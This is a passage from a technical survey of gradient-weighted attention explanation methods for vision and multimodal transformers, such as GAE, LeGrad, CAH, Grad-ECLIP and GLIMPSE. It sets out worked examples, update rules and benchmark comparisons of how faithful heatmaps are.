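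| Sum of CLS rows | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of all rows (Grad-SAM) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Only GAE's ranking changes with the scale. Grad-SAM ranks b first because it counts the full 0.2 that b contributed through a in layer 1. In the example with the sky, it would give the ear and the sky 0.05 each. This is better than leaving the ear nearly dark, but Grad-SAM counts the same evidence once at each step, so content that passes through many positions gets more total credit than content that goes straight to the CLS token.

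Barkan and colleagues compared Grad-SAM with other ways of ranking words but not with GAE, so their results don't show whether adding works better than multiplying.

*LeGrad*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, also averages the layers. It computes a separate class score for each layer by averaging the layer's token vectors and applying the final classifier to the result. It then takes the positive gradients of that score with respect to the layer's attention map and averages them over heads and rows. The method therefore doesn't need to trace anything through later layers. But it applies a classifier trained on the final layer's output to intermediate vectors, which may not be in a form the classifier can use.

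The *LeGrad* paper includes deletion tests on four sizes of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers blanked out up to 90% of each picture, most relevant regions first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. On the smallest model, GAE scored 18.7 and LeGrad 15.1. The gap widened with each larger size, reaching 29.2 against 21.3 on the largest. This fits with multiplication doing more harm in deeper networks, but LeGrad differs from GAE in too many other ways to be sure. LeGrad also processed 96 pictures per second against 21 for GAE, which the paper attributes to adding the layers instead of multiplying matrices.

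### Leaving out the early layers

A plain sum still includes the early layers, which several papers describe as noisy. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) examined this using DecompX, a method that splits each token's vector into parts from the different input tokens and follows those parts to the output. Starting DecompX at the first layer produced noisy maps, and starting it at a later layer made them much better.

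PLUS restarts an explanation method from each layer in turn, treating that layer's input as the model's input, and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS does the same but begins at the middle layer. In experiments that varied the starting point, the first and middle layers were the best places to begin.

In tests on two ImageNet classifiers and one X-ray classifier, DecompX with SkipPLUS generally did better than every other method, including GAE. GAE had been the strongest earlier method but did poorly on one of the models, EVA Large. Since DecompX also differs from GAE in how it measures contributions, the result doesn't show that GAE would improve if it skipped layers. Adding SkipPLUS or PLUS to other methods often helped, and usually did little harm when it didn't.

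Mehri and colleagues also found that multiplication can erase nearly all of a map. ALTI with rollout produced almost entirely black maps on ViT-Base and did worse than a random order, because it sets some values to zero and then multiplies small numbers over many layers. GAE didn't have this problem on any of the three models, probably because it adds the old R at full strength in every layer, so the single-layer terms remain however small the products become.

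*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports similar noise in DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Ordinary rollout accumulated noise from the early layers, while the last layer's attention shifted towards the background. Rollout over a selected range of layers needs no gradients, yet it matched or beat a gradient-weighted method in most of the settings the paper focuses on.

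The best choice of layers depends on the model. In *LeGrad*'s deletion test, the smallest OpenCLIP model did best with only a few layers, while two larger ones improved with more, up to a point. Even models with the same architecture differed. In two of three versions of ViT-Large trained on different data, the last layer contributed most to the map, and in the third, the second-to-last layer did.

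*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) adds gradient-weighted maps from a starting layer onwards and chooses that layer automatically. It tries different starting layers on a validation set and keeps the one that scores best in a test that inserts or deletes parts of the picture. Within a layer, it weights each head based on the total size of its gradients.

FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation on all five of Ali and colleagues' image collections, compared with rollout, LRP, Grad-CAM and two methods that work with any model. Faithfulness correlation compares the relevance assigned to parts of an image with how much the output changes when those parts are altered. But the correlations were only between 0.03 and 0.16, and on the flower images FocusViT scored 0.035 against 0.032 for LRP. FocusViT also had an advantage because its starting layer had already been tuned for faithfulness.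 Ali and colleagues didn't include GAE or a version of FocusViT that used every layer, so the benefit of choosing the starting layer is still unclear.

### Cumulative Asset Holdings

Cui and Fan propose to replace GAE with a method called Cumulative Asset Holdings (CAH). It uses Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They don't apply this to the attention maps, because the maps and the value vectors both come from the same features and can't vary independently. They apply it to the token vectors that enter each attention layer, and add up each patch's scores over the layers:

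CAHᵢ = Σₗ IGᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where IGᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the Integrated Gradients score of position i in the input to layer l.

They explain the method as a zero-sum game in which the patches are members of a clan whose total wealth equals the model's output. CLS joins the clan with nothing. Each layer is a meeting where the members redistribute their wealth, and after the last meeting CLS owns all of it. A patch's CAH score is the sum of what it owned before each meeting.

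Integrated Gradients on a single later layer is not enough, because by then the CLS token holds part of the output, and its share can't easily be divided among the patches. Before the first layer, the CLS token holds almost nothing, so the scores there assign nearly the whole output to the patches. CAH adds the later layers to describe the whole process.

Adding the layers' scores makes a patch's total depend on how long its position holds content as well as how much it contributes. Suppose one patch contributes 3 to the logit and passes its content to the CLS token in layer 2. It is credited with 3 before each of the first two layers, so its CAH score is 6. Another patch contributes only 1 but doesn't pass on its content until layer 12, so it scores 12 and appears twice as bright. Cui and Fan allow different weights for the layers but don't say how to choose them.

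CAH doesn't undo the mixing either. When content moves from the ear to the sky, the sky position gets the credit from then on.

Cui and Fan show CAH maps for ViT-Base but don't test them against GAE's. They reject deletion tests because removing part of a picture destroys the relationships between its parts. They judge CAH only by its attribution error, which measures how far the sum of the contributions is from the model's output. A small error is desirable, but it is weak evidence that each patch got the right share, because an explanation that credited the entire output to one corner patch would have no error.

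CAH also takes much more computation than GAE. Cui and Fan use 256 steps per layer, so a 12-layer model needs about 3,000 gradient calculations per picture, while GAE needs one backward pass.

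## Models that join images and text or generate their output

In a ViT, every token comes from the same image, so GAE needs only one relevance map. A model that answers questions about images has two sets of tokens, words and image regions, and may process them in separate layers. Attention rollout and transformer attribution have rules only for attention within one set. Chefer and colleagues added rules for attention between two sets.

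### Attention within and between sets of tokens

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images, puts the words and image regions into one sequence with a separator between them, so self-attention can move content from a region to a word just as it does between two words. GAE treats this sequence like the patches of a ViT, and the CLS row gives a score for each word and region.

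In co-attention, the queries come from one set and the keys and values from the other. LXMERT does the same task as VisualBERT but keeps words and image regions in separate sets, with co-attention layers that let each set attend to the other. With 10 words and 36 regions, the map for words attending to regions has 10 rows and 36 columns, and the map for regions attending to words has 36 rows and 10 columns.

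Encoder-decoder attention is like co-attention that runs in only one direction. In DETR, which detects objects in images, an encoder processes the image with self-attention. A decoder then starts from learned vectors called object queries, each of which can come to describe one object. The queries attend to each other and to the encoded image, but the image does not attend to the queries.

### Four maps and their update rules

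For a model like LXMERT, GAE keeps four relevance maps, with t for text and i for image:

| Map | What its entries measure | Starting values |
|---|---|---|
| R_tt | How much each word counts for each text position | Identity matrix |
| R_ii | How much each region counts for each image position | Identity matrix |
| R_ti | How much each region counts for each text position | Zeros |
| R_it | How much each word counts for each image position | Zeros |

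The cross maps start at zero because neither side contains anything from the other before the first co-attention layer.

A self-attention layer on the text side changes two maps:

R_tt ← R_tt + ĀR_tt

R_ti ← R_ti + ĀR_ti

The first line is the rule for a ViT. The second accounts for image content that the text positions already hold. If the word "cat" has picked up content from the cat's ear and the CLS token then draws on "cat", the CLS token also receives some of the content from the ear.

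A co-attention layer in which the text draws on the image also changes two maps:

R_ti ← R_ti + R̄_ttᵀĀR̄_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + ĀR_it

Here Ā is the rectangular gradient-weighted map, and the superscript T denotes the transpose. The factor R̄_ii traces each image position back to the regions whose content it contains. The last line accounts for words whose information reaches a text position through the image. For attention in the opposite direction, GAE uses the same equations with t and i swapped.

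GAE produces the normalised self-attention maps R̄_tt and R̄_ii by subtracting the identity matrix from each map, dividing each row of the remainder by its sum, and adding the identity back. Chefer and colleagues do this because multiplying by gradients makes the remainder tiny, while the identity gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Normalisation gives equal weight to a token's own content and what it has taken in from other tokens, which its own content would otherwise far outweigh.

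### One co-attention step

Take two text tokens, CLS and "cat", and two image patches, an ear and some sky. Suppose earlier self-attention layers have added these rows to the identity matrices:

- CLS has 0.01 for itself and 0.03 for "cat", and "cat" has 0.02 for itself.
- The ear has 0.02 for itself, and the sky has 0.03 for the ear and 0.01 for itself.

Normalising the CLS row gives (0.25, 0.75), and adding the identity gives (1.25, 0.75). The row for "cat" becomes (0, 2), the ear's row (2, 0) and the sky's row (0.75, 1.25). The text now draws on the image:

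| | Ear | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| CLS, entries of Ā | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "cat", entries of Ā | 0.10 | 0 |
| CLS, after multiplying by R̄_ii | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| "cat", after multiplying by R̄_ii | 0.20 | 0 |
| **CLS, added to R_ti** | **0.0875** | **0.0625** |
| **"cat", added to R_ti** | **0.4525** | **0.0375** |

The CLS token draws twice as much on the sky as on the ear, but the ear ends up brighter because the sky position already held content from the ear. Without normalisation, the CLS row would be about 0.022 for the ear and 0.041 for the sky. The cross rule can therefore correct for mixing much more strongly than GAE's self-attention rule. R_tt doesn't change in this step because R_it is still zero.

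Normalising also avoids the mismatch of units in this product. The rows of R̄ contain shares, so Ā is the only factor that depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying every logit by 10 therefore multiplies the new term by 10. The self-attention rules still multiply contributions together.

The normalisation always assigns half of each row's total in R̄ to the token itself and half to its context, the same 50:50 assumption that Ferrando and colleagues criticise in attention rollout. A CLS row of (0.0001, 0.0003) would also normalise to (0.25, 0.75), even though the earlier layers had barely affected the score.

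Swapping rows and columns is harder to justify. In the last step of the example, the "cat" row receives 0.75 times what CLS drew from the image, because CLS held content from "cat". A row of the new term therefore collects the image content that reached every position that held content from a particular word. In the self-attention rules, a row collects the content that reached a single position. Chefer and colleagues explain that both sides already contain context, but they don't explain why the two rules should treat rows differently.

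### Which row to read

LXMERT's classifier uses the CLS token, which is the first text token. The CLS row in R_tt contains the scores for the words, and the CLS row in R_ti contains the scores for the image regions.

DETR needs only three maps: one for the encoder, one for the object queries, and one from the queries to the image. There is no map from the image to the queries, so the last co-attention rule isn't needed. To explain the fifth detected object, a user reads the fifth row of the query-to-image map, so two cats in one photograph get different heatmaps. Before GAE, users could only adapt methods made for self-attention to DETR, and GAE improved scores most on DETR.

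### CLIP and the dispute over Grad-ECLIP

CLIP has two sets of tokens but no attention between them, so GAE's cross maps would stay at zero. One encoder turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and the model outputs the similarity between the two vectors. Users take the gradient of this similarity and make a separate map for each encoder. The picture's map still depends on the caption, because the caption affects the gradients.

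InterpretDL, a library of explanation methods for the PaddlePaddle framework, implements GAE for CLIP this way. By default, it starts at layer 11, counting from 0, so in a 12-layer encoder it uses only the last layer. With no other layers to multiply by, the map can't trace content back to where it came from. The library's versions for text and image classifiers depart from the published formula differently, by averaging the attention weights and the gradients separately over the heads before multiplying them. In the earlier two-head example, this gives token b a score of 0 instead of 0.10, so two maps labelled GAE can differ just because different software produced them.

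Grad-ECLIP is an alternative to GAE designed for CLIP. Zhao, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare it with GAE, which they call GAME, and several other methods. Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the CLS token's attention output and multiplies it by each patch's value vector. It then weights the result with a looser version of attention, based on the angle between the query and the key, because its designers consider softmax weights too sparse.

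Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, point out that the first part is the gradient of the attention weight. This follows from the same chain rule that explains GAE's product, (∂y/∂Oᵢ) · Vⱼ = ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ. They wrote an attention-based version of Grad-ECLIP, which gave almost the same results as the original on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

Their main objection is that Grad-ECLIP merges the heads of the layer it explains into a single head without retraining. They tested what this does to CLIP on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers:

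| Version of CLIP | Correct class ranked first |
|---|---|
| Original | 55.90% |
| Last image layer merged | 2.22% |
| Last text layer merged | 51.93% |
| Last eight text layers merged | 31.29% |

Grad-ECLIP uses the merged last layer for images and the last eight merged layers for text. Its image maps therefore explain a model that can barely do the task. In one of Cui and Fan's examples, the altered model gave a mismatched picture and caption a similarity of 22.53 but gave two correct pairs only about 17.5 each.

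Grad-ECLIP's looser attention can also rank two patches in the opposite order from the model's real attention. For a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so real attention gives more weight to the second patch. Grad-ECLIP gives more weight to the first, because the cosine similarities are 0.8 and about 0.71.

This is a serious objection to calling the maps faithful, but they may still be useful. In Cui and Fan's deletion test, masking the first batch of top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 51.6%. Without the looser attention, accuracy fell further, to 49.1%, which suggests that this step makes the ranking worse. They did not test a random order or GAE for comparison, so it isn't clear how good either result is.

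Cui and Fan also argue, less convincingly, that a map should match the model's performance, and that a good-looking map for a weak similarity score must be wrong. Most heatmaps are rescaled to their own brightest patch, so a weak score can produce a map as vivid as a strong one. Cui and Fan acknowledge a stake in the matter, since reviewers of their other papers had repeatedly asked for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP.

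GAE leaves the model and its heads unchanged, so the objection about altered models doesn't apply to it.

### Models that write text

A language model generates one token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary, so a user explains each token separately. In many models that take images as input, the image patches and text form one sequence, so GAE's self-attention rule is enough. To explain a generated token, a user takes the gradient of that token's logit and reads the row of the relevance matrix for the position just before it, where the model made the prediction.

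The map depends on which output token is being explained. If a model writes "This is a clay tennis court", the evidence from the picture is likely to appear in the map for "clay". The word "court" is easy to predict from "tennis", so its map may hardly involve the picture. The gradient calculation also holds the words already written fixed, so it leaves out the picture's influence on the choice of those words.

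A user who wants one map for the whole answer can either add the logits and run one backward pass, or make a map for each token and combine them. The results differ because GAE removes negative values. Suppose a patch contributes 0.3 to the logit of "cat" and −0.2 to the logit of "sofa" through the same attention weight. Adding the logits first gives the patch 0.1, while adding the separate maps gives it 0.3.

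Most text generators use causal masking (no token can draw on later ones), which favours early tokens when a method multiplies attention maps across layers. Suppose three tokens spread their attention evenly over all the tokens available to them, so their rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After two layers, ignoring residual connections, the third token gets 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. The first token scores highest because more paths lead back to it, even though no head gave it more weight than the other available tokens.

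In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use token-level maps to look for hallucinations, statements that the picture doesn't support. They argue that attention alone can't reliably distinguish hallucinations from correct output, so they combine it with gradients to measure how strongly each generated token is grounded.

### GLIMPSE

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) makes a gradient-weighted map for each generated token and combines these into one map for the answer. It gives more weight to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate strongly to the question. It also weights heads and layers, favoring later layers by design.

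Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using pictures and questions for which people had marked the areas they needed to see. One test compares each map with the human ones. In the other two, Shen removed the top-ranked patches or restored them to a blurred picture, and measured how likely the model still found its original answer:

| Method | Rank correlation with human maps | Removing top 30% (lower is better) | Restoring top 30% (higher is better) |
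|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| GAE, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | not applicable | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GAE over all layers did worse than raw attention on every measure here. Shen attributes this to noise from the early layers. The build-up of paths towards early tokens could also contribute, and using only the last 12 layers would reduce both problems.

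GLIMPSE succeeds mostly because it favors later layers. Without that preference, its correlation with human maps fell from 0.250 to −0.167, about as bad as GAE over all layers. Ignoring the model's confidence in each token lowered the correlation to 0.185, while using a plain average of the heads lowered it only to 0.234. Shen reports the settings that scored best, which probably overstates GLIMPSE's performance somewhat. Shen also reports that GLIMPSE had the strongest overall faithfulness across eight models and two benchmarks.

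People who knew nothing about Qwen's computation made the maps in the last row of the table, yet those maps beat every explanation method. A good score on these tests may therefore partly reflect finding the relevant object, which the model usually needs too.

Weighting tokens by confidence can also hide errors. When Shen asked a model what was in some dishes, it listed noodles that weren't there. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area without any, but the model's confidence in the word was low, so that map had little weight in the combined one. The separate token maps are therefore a better first place to look for hallucinations.

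### Reading charts

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, adapt AG-CAM to models that answer questions about charts. AG-CAM multiplies attention by positive gradients. To get the gradients, they add up the highest logit at every position in the sequence and run one backward pass from the sum. They combine the layers by addition instead of multiplication, and make a separate map for each word of the question.

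This takes little compute, but the target is only loosely related to the answer. Many of the positions are in the question, where the highest logit marks the model's prediction for a word the user has already written. A patch can therefore be bright because it helped predict words in the question.

The maps still showed differences between models. For a bar chart and the question "What is the average internet speed in Japan?", all four open models linked the words "speed" and "Japan" to the same words on the chart. ChartGemma, a small model trained on charts, was the only one to clearly highlight Japan's bar and the only one to answer correctly. In another case, Dong and Crisan added step-by-step instructions to a question about the rise in the oil price from April to August. The map then put more weight on those two months, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

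A map that highlights the right part of an image doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When ChartGemma was asked which city's metro had the most stations, its map was brightest on Shanghai, the correct city, but the model answered Beijing.

The evidence is mostly examples. Dong and Crisan found that the maps differed between layers and between words, so they had to choose a representative one to compare with marks that people had drawn on the charts. They concede that interpreting the maps "can be more of an art than a science". They found layer 13 of ChartGemma the clearest, but choosing the layer that looks most sensible favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

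### Robot control

In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal and colleagues explain Evo-1, a robot controller that outputs a series of movements. Evo-1 starts with random noise and refines it over 32 steps into a plan of 50 actions. At every step, 50 action tokens use encoder-decoder attention to draw on 1,025 tokens that represent the camera pictures, the instruction and the robot's state.

With no class to choose, they square all the outputs, add them over the 32 steps and take the gradient of the total, which needs only one backward pass. An output near zero contributes almost nothing to this total, so the map mainly shows what made the outputs large and may omit evidence that kept the robot still.

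For attention from actions to context, they add the weighted layers at each step and average the sums over the steps. They then combine this average with a map of the self-attention layers that process the pictures and instruction, giving that map 90% of the weight.

To test the maps, Agrawal and colleagues hid or kept parts of the picture while a simulated robot carried out its task. The figures are success rates in percent on two collections of tasks:

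| Test | Random patches | Raw attention, early layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |

GRAF-VLA was clearly better on Meta-World, but raw attention from the early layers did better on LIBERO in both of these tests. This was despite Agrawal and colleagues tuning GRAF-VLA's settings for LIBERO but not the attention method's. With 70% of the patches kept, GRAF-VLA led by 86.0 to 80.8. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's second camera may make up for patches hidden in the first camera's view. They didn't test GAE, so the results don't show how much their changes to GAE's rules help.

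The maps also highlight corners of the image that are irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues think the vision encoder stores information about the whole scene there and that the model actually uses it. Some researchers make a similar argument about attention sinks.

### Memory and access

GAE needs every attention map and its gradient. The number of attention weights is layers × heads × tokens², which makes long inputs expensive:

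| Model and input | Attention weights | Memory at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 197 tokens | 5.6 million | 11 megabytes |
| 32 layers, 32 heads, 2,048 tokens | 4.3 billion | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 32 layers, 32 heads, 32,768 tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 terabytes |

The gradients take up the same amount of memory again. Causal masking sets almost half the weights to zero, but half of 2.2 terabytes is still far more than a single GPU can hold. Explaining every token of a 200-token answer also takes 200 backward passes.

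In a model with only self-attention, GAE doesn't have to store everything at once. The heatmap is one row r of the final table, which a program can compute from the last layer to the first with r ← r + rĀ. In the earlier two-layer example, this gives the same 0.27 and 0.20. The program can recompute one head's map at a time during the backward pass. At 32,768 tokens, the map and its gradient take about 4.3 gigabytes. This method needs custom code and still has to process all 1.1 trillion weights. It doesn't work for LXMERT, because the cross rule needs the complete self-attention maps to normalise their rows.

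Modern language models usually avoid storing attention maps. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention save memory by computing the softmax and the weighted sum of values together, in small blocks, and discarding the weights. GAE needs both the maps and their gradients, so it can't run on these kernels directly. A user has to switch to a slower implementation that returns the full maps, or write code that recomputes them.

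*ATMAN* (2023) avoids backpropagation for this reason. It changes the attention given to a token and to similar tokens, then measures the effect on the output. The paper reports better results than gradient-based methods on several metrics and models, with much less memory. But the method requires running the model repeatedly, and it still needs access to the network's internals to change the attention.

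Closed models allow neither approach. Dong and Crisan could make maps for their four open models, but for GPT-4o and Gemini they could only score the answers. GPT-4o was the best model in the study, averaging about 93% on their 12 chart questions, compared with about 58% for ChartGemma. Open models can also be expensive to examine. The online demo of their method needs a GPU that costs about $1,300 a month, so they don't keep it running.

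## How the maps are tested and how well they score

Researchers test heatmaps mainly in two ways. A deletion test removes parts of the input and measures the effect on the model, which gives evidence about faithfulness. A mask test compares the heatmap with a person's outline of the object, which gives evidence mostly about plausibility.

### Deletion curves

In a deletion test, the researcher removes patches in order of their relevance on the map and records how the model's accuracy changes. If the map reflects what the model depends on, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant patches are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. Chefer and colleagues call these two versions positive and negative perturbation, respectively.

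Suppose a classifier gets 80% of its test pictures right, and its accuracy changes as follows when patches are removed:

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Random | 80 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Least relevant first | 80 | 78 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 59.5 |

The last column summarizes each row as the area under its curve, which is the average accuracy over the whole test. Each step contributes its width times the average of the accuracies at its two ends, so the first row's area is 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 27.5. A good map has a low area in the first row and a high area in the last.

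The area also depends on the model's original accuracy and on how the researcher removes patches, so areas from different papers are not comparable, even when both papers use ImageNet.

An insertion test instead starts from a blurred or blank picture and restores the most relevant parts first, so a faster recovery is better. Some papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

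All these tests use only the order in which a map ranks the patches. A map that gives two patches relevances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. SaCo, which compares groups of pixels with different relevance, was designed to also take the size of the relevance values into account.

### Overlap with object masks

A mask test needs a yes or no for every patch, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. Chefer and colleagues use Otsu's method in one of their experiments. It tries every cutoff and keeps the one that makes the values on each side of it as similar to each other as possible. For relevances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the cutoff falls between 0.3 and 0.8.

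The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which mIoU averages over many pictures. If a dog covers 40 patches and the map marks 20, of which 15 are on the dog, the two regions share 15 patches and cover 45 in total, so the IoU is 15/45, or 0.33.

The pointing game is more lenient. A map passes if its brightest point falls on the object or inside a box drawn around it.

### GAE's results in 2021

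Chefer and colleagues ran the deletion test on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation set. These are the areas when they explained the class that the model predicted:

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
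| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Partial LRP weights the heads of the last layer by their LRP relevance. GAE was clearly better than raw attention but practically tied with transformer attribution. When the researchers computed maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, GAE's scores improved to 16.72 and 55.67, which is some evidence that its maps depend on the class.

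For models that answer questions about pictures, they drew 10,000 questions at random from a validation set and removed image regions and words in separate tests. These are the areas with the most relevant tokens removed first:

| Model and tokens removed | GAE | Transformer attribution | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image regions | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, words | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 39.29 |
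| VisualBERT, image regions | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT, words | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 40.77 |

Only the first row tests GAE's rules for cross-attention, where one set of tokens draws on another. GAE's lead of about 3 points over raw attention is more meaningful than its size suggests, because the possible range is narrow. LXMERT can guess many answers from the question alone, so its accuracy stays between roughly 40% and 70% however many regions are missing. With the least relevant regions removed first, GAE scored 63.24 against 61.34 for raw attention, and the model kept most of its accuracy after losing more than 80% of the picture.

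LXMERT's map for words comes mainly from self-attention, and there GAE and transformer attribution score almost identically. On the image regions of VisualBERT, which uses only self-attention, the two methods differ by half a point, about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 questions. On VisualBERT's words, however, GAE led by 2.25 points.

GAE's largest lead was on DETR, the object detector. Chefer and colleagues took 5,000 pictures from the COCO collection and kept the detections with a probability above 50%. They then turned each heatmap into a mask with Otsu's method and scored the masks by average precision, a standard measure for detectors that rewards finding objects without false alarms:

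| Method | Average precision | Large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| GAE | 13.1 | 24.6 |

These scores come from an easier version of the test. COCO normally requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match, but Chefer and colleagues lowered this to 0.2, so the dog mask with an IoU of 0.33 would count. They also left out small objects. They explain that heatmaps aren't meant to be masks and often have holes, and that every method benefited from the change. Under a stricter threshold, GAE was two to three times better than chance and the other methods were only slightly better.

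The baselines were also weak. For example, the version of transformer attribution that Chefer and colleagues adapted to DETR used only the last attention map between the object queries and the image. The result is good evidence that cross-attention needs its own rules, but it doesn't show that GAE's rules are the best.

### Comparisons by other groups

*LeGrad* contains the most direct independent test of GAE, and its own method scored better than GAE in the deletion tests. When the most relevant regions were removed first, GAE beat raw attention by 1.6 to 3.1 points on all four sizes of OpenCLIP. TextSpan, a CLIP method that compares intermediate features with the text and needs no gradients, also beat GAE on all four.

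The same paper's mask tests are less kind to GAE. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, GAE reached a mean IoU of 47.5, compared with 43.8 for raw attention and 58.7 for LeGrad. On OpenImagesV7, which has thousands of object categories, the scores were much further apart:

| Method | Smallest model | Larger | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| Rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
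| GAE | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

Rollout beats GAE here on two of the three models, although GAE beat rollout on all three in the deletion test. Part of the reason may be the fixed cutoff of 0.5 used to turn the maps into masks. If each map is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a single bright background patch can push the whole object below the cutoff. For example, if that patch has a relevance of 1.0 and every patch on the object has 0.4, the mask contains only the background patch. This mistake would barely change the deletion score, because the object's patches still rank right after the background patch.

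Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, adapted GAE to a detector for self-driving cars that combines six cameras. They masked parts of the camera images in the order each method ranked them and measured detection quality. GAE did better than a random order but worse than taking the largest raw attention weight over all heads and layers. They suggest that GAE's rules may not suit a model without an encoder.

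Another of their methods, which they call Grad-CAM, averages GAE's gradient-weighted maps across layers instead of multiplying them. It was one of the two best methods in the test, so GAE's weakness there probably lies in how it combines the layers. This fits Cui and Fan's finding on ViT-Base that a plain sum works just as well.

Recent comparisons often leave GAE out. The row labelled "Chefer1" in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation* (Buratti et al., July 2026) is the older transformer attribution method, not GAE. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes another gradient method for vision transformers, also compares against transformer attribution. GAE and transformer attribution scored nearly the same on ViT-Base in 2021, so the older method's results can roughly stand in for GAE's on that model.

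On that basis, GAE would now be mid-table. Buratti and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and repeated the test with three ways of filling in the removed pixels. Higher is better:

| Method | Mean colour | Black | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
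| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| ViT-CX | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

TIS and ViT-CX mask parts of the input and run the model again, and MUTEX builds masks from the attention maps. All three need a lot of computation. TIS needs about 47 times as much computation per picture as transformer attribution, while GradSkip needs less than a fifth as much. In the pointing game, the map's brightest point fell on the object in 77% of pictures for transformer attribution and 87% for GradSkip.

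### Whether rankings hold

The three best methods in Buratti and colleagues' table keep the same ranks whatever replaces the removed pixels, but the order below them is less stable. ViT-CX ranked ninth of eleven methods when the mean colour replaced those pixels and fourth when random values did, even though its maps were the same.

Changing the model or the data can matter just as much. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, GAE scored well above AttnLRP on ViT-Base but well below it on EVA2-S. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, a close relative of GAE. Grad-CAM did better on all four vision transformers, for both blood cells and breast ultrasound, although it had come last by a wide margin in Chefer and colleagues' test on ViT.

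Part of that disagreement may arise because "Grad-CAM" refers to more than one method for transformers. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the attention maps of the last layer, while others apply it to the token vectors.

Larger studies have found the same instability. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods on six architectures and four datasets, and the rankings often differed between settings. They were highly consistent only between training stages of the same model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

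Nishankar and colleagues didn't test GAE. They could apply attention rollout to only one of their seven transformers, because the others have no CLS token that draws on the whole image. GAE also takes its map from the CLS token's row, so it would face the same limit without changes.

On image classifiers, GAE's most repeatable result is that it scores higher than raw attention. Its rank among the stronger methods depends on the model, the data and the test.

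### Pictures the model has never seen

A deletion test can't separate two possible causes of a drop in accuracy. The removed patches may have contained evidence the classifier needed, or the classifier may handle the damaged image poorly because it was trained on whole photographs and has rarely been given one with half its patches painted grey.

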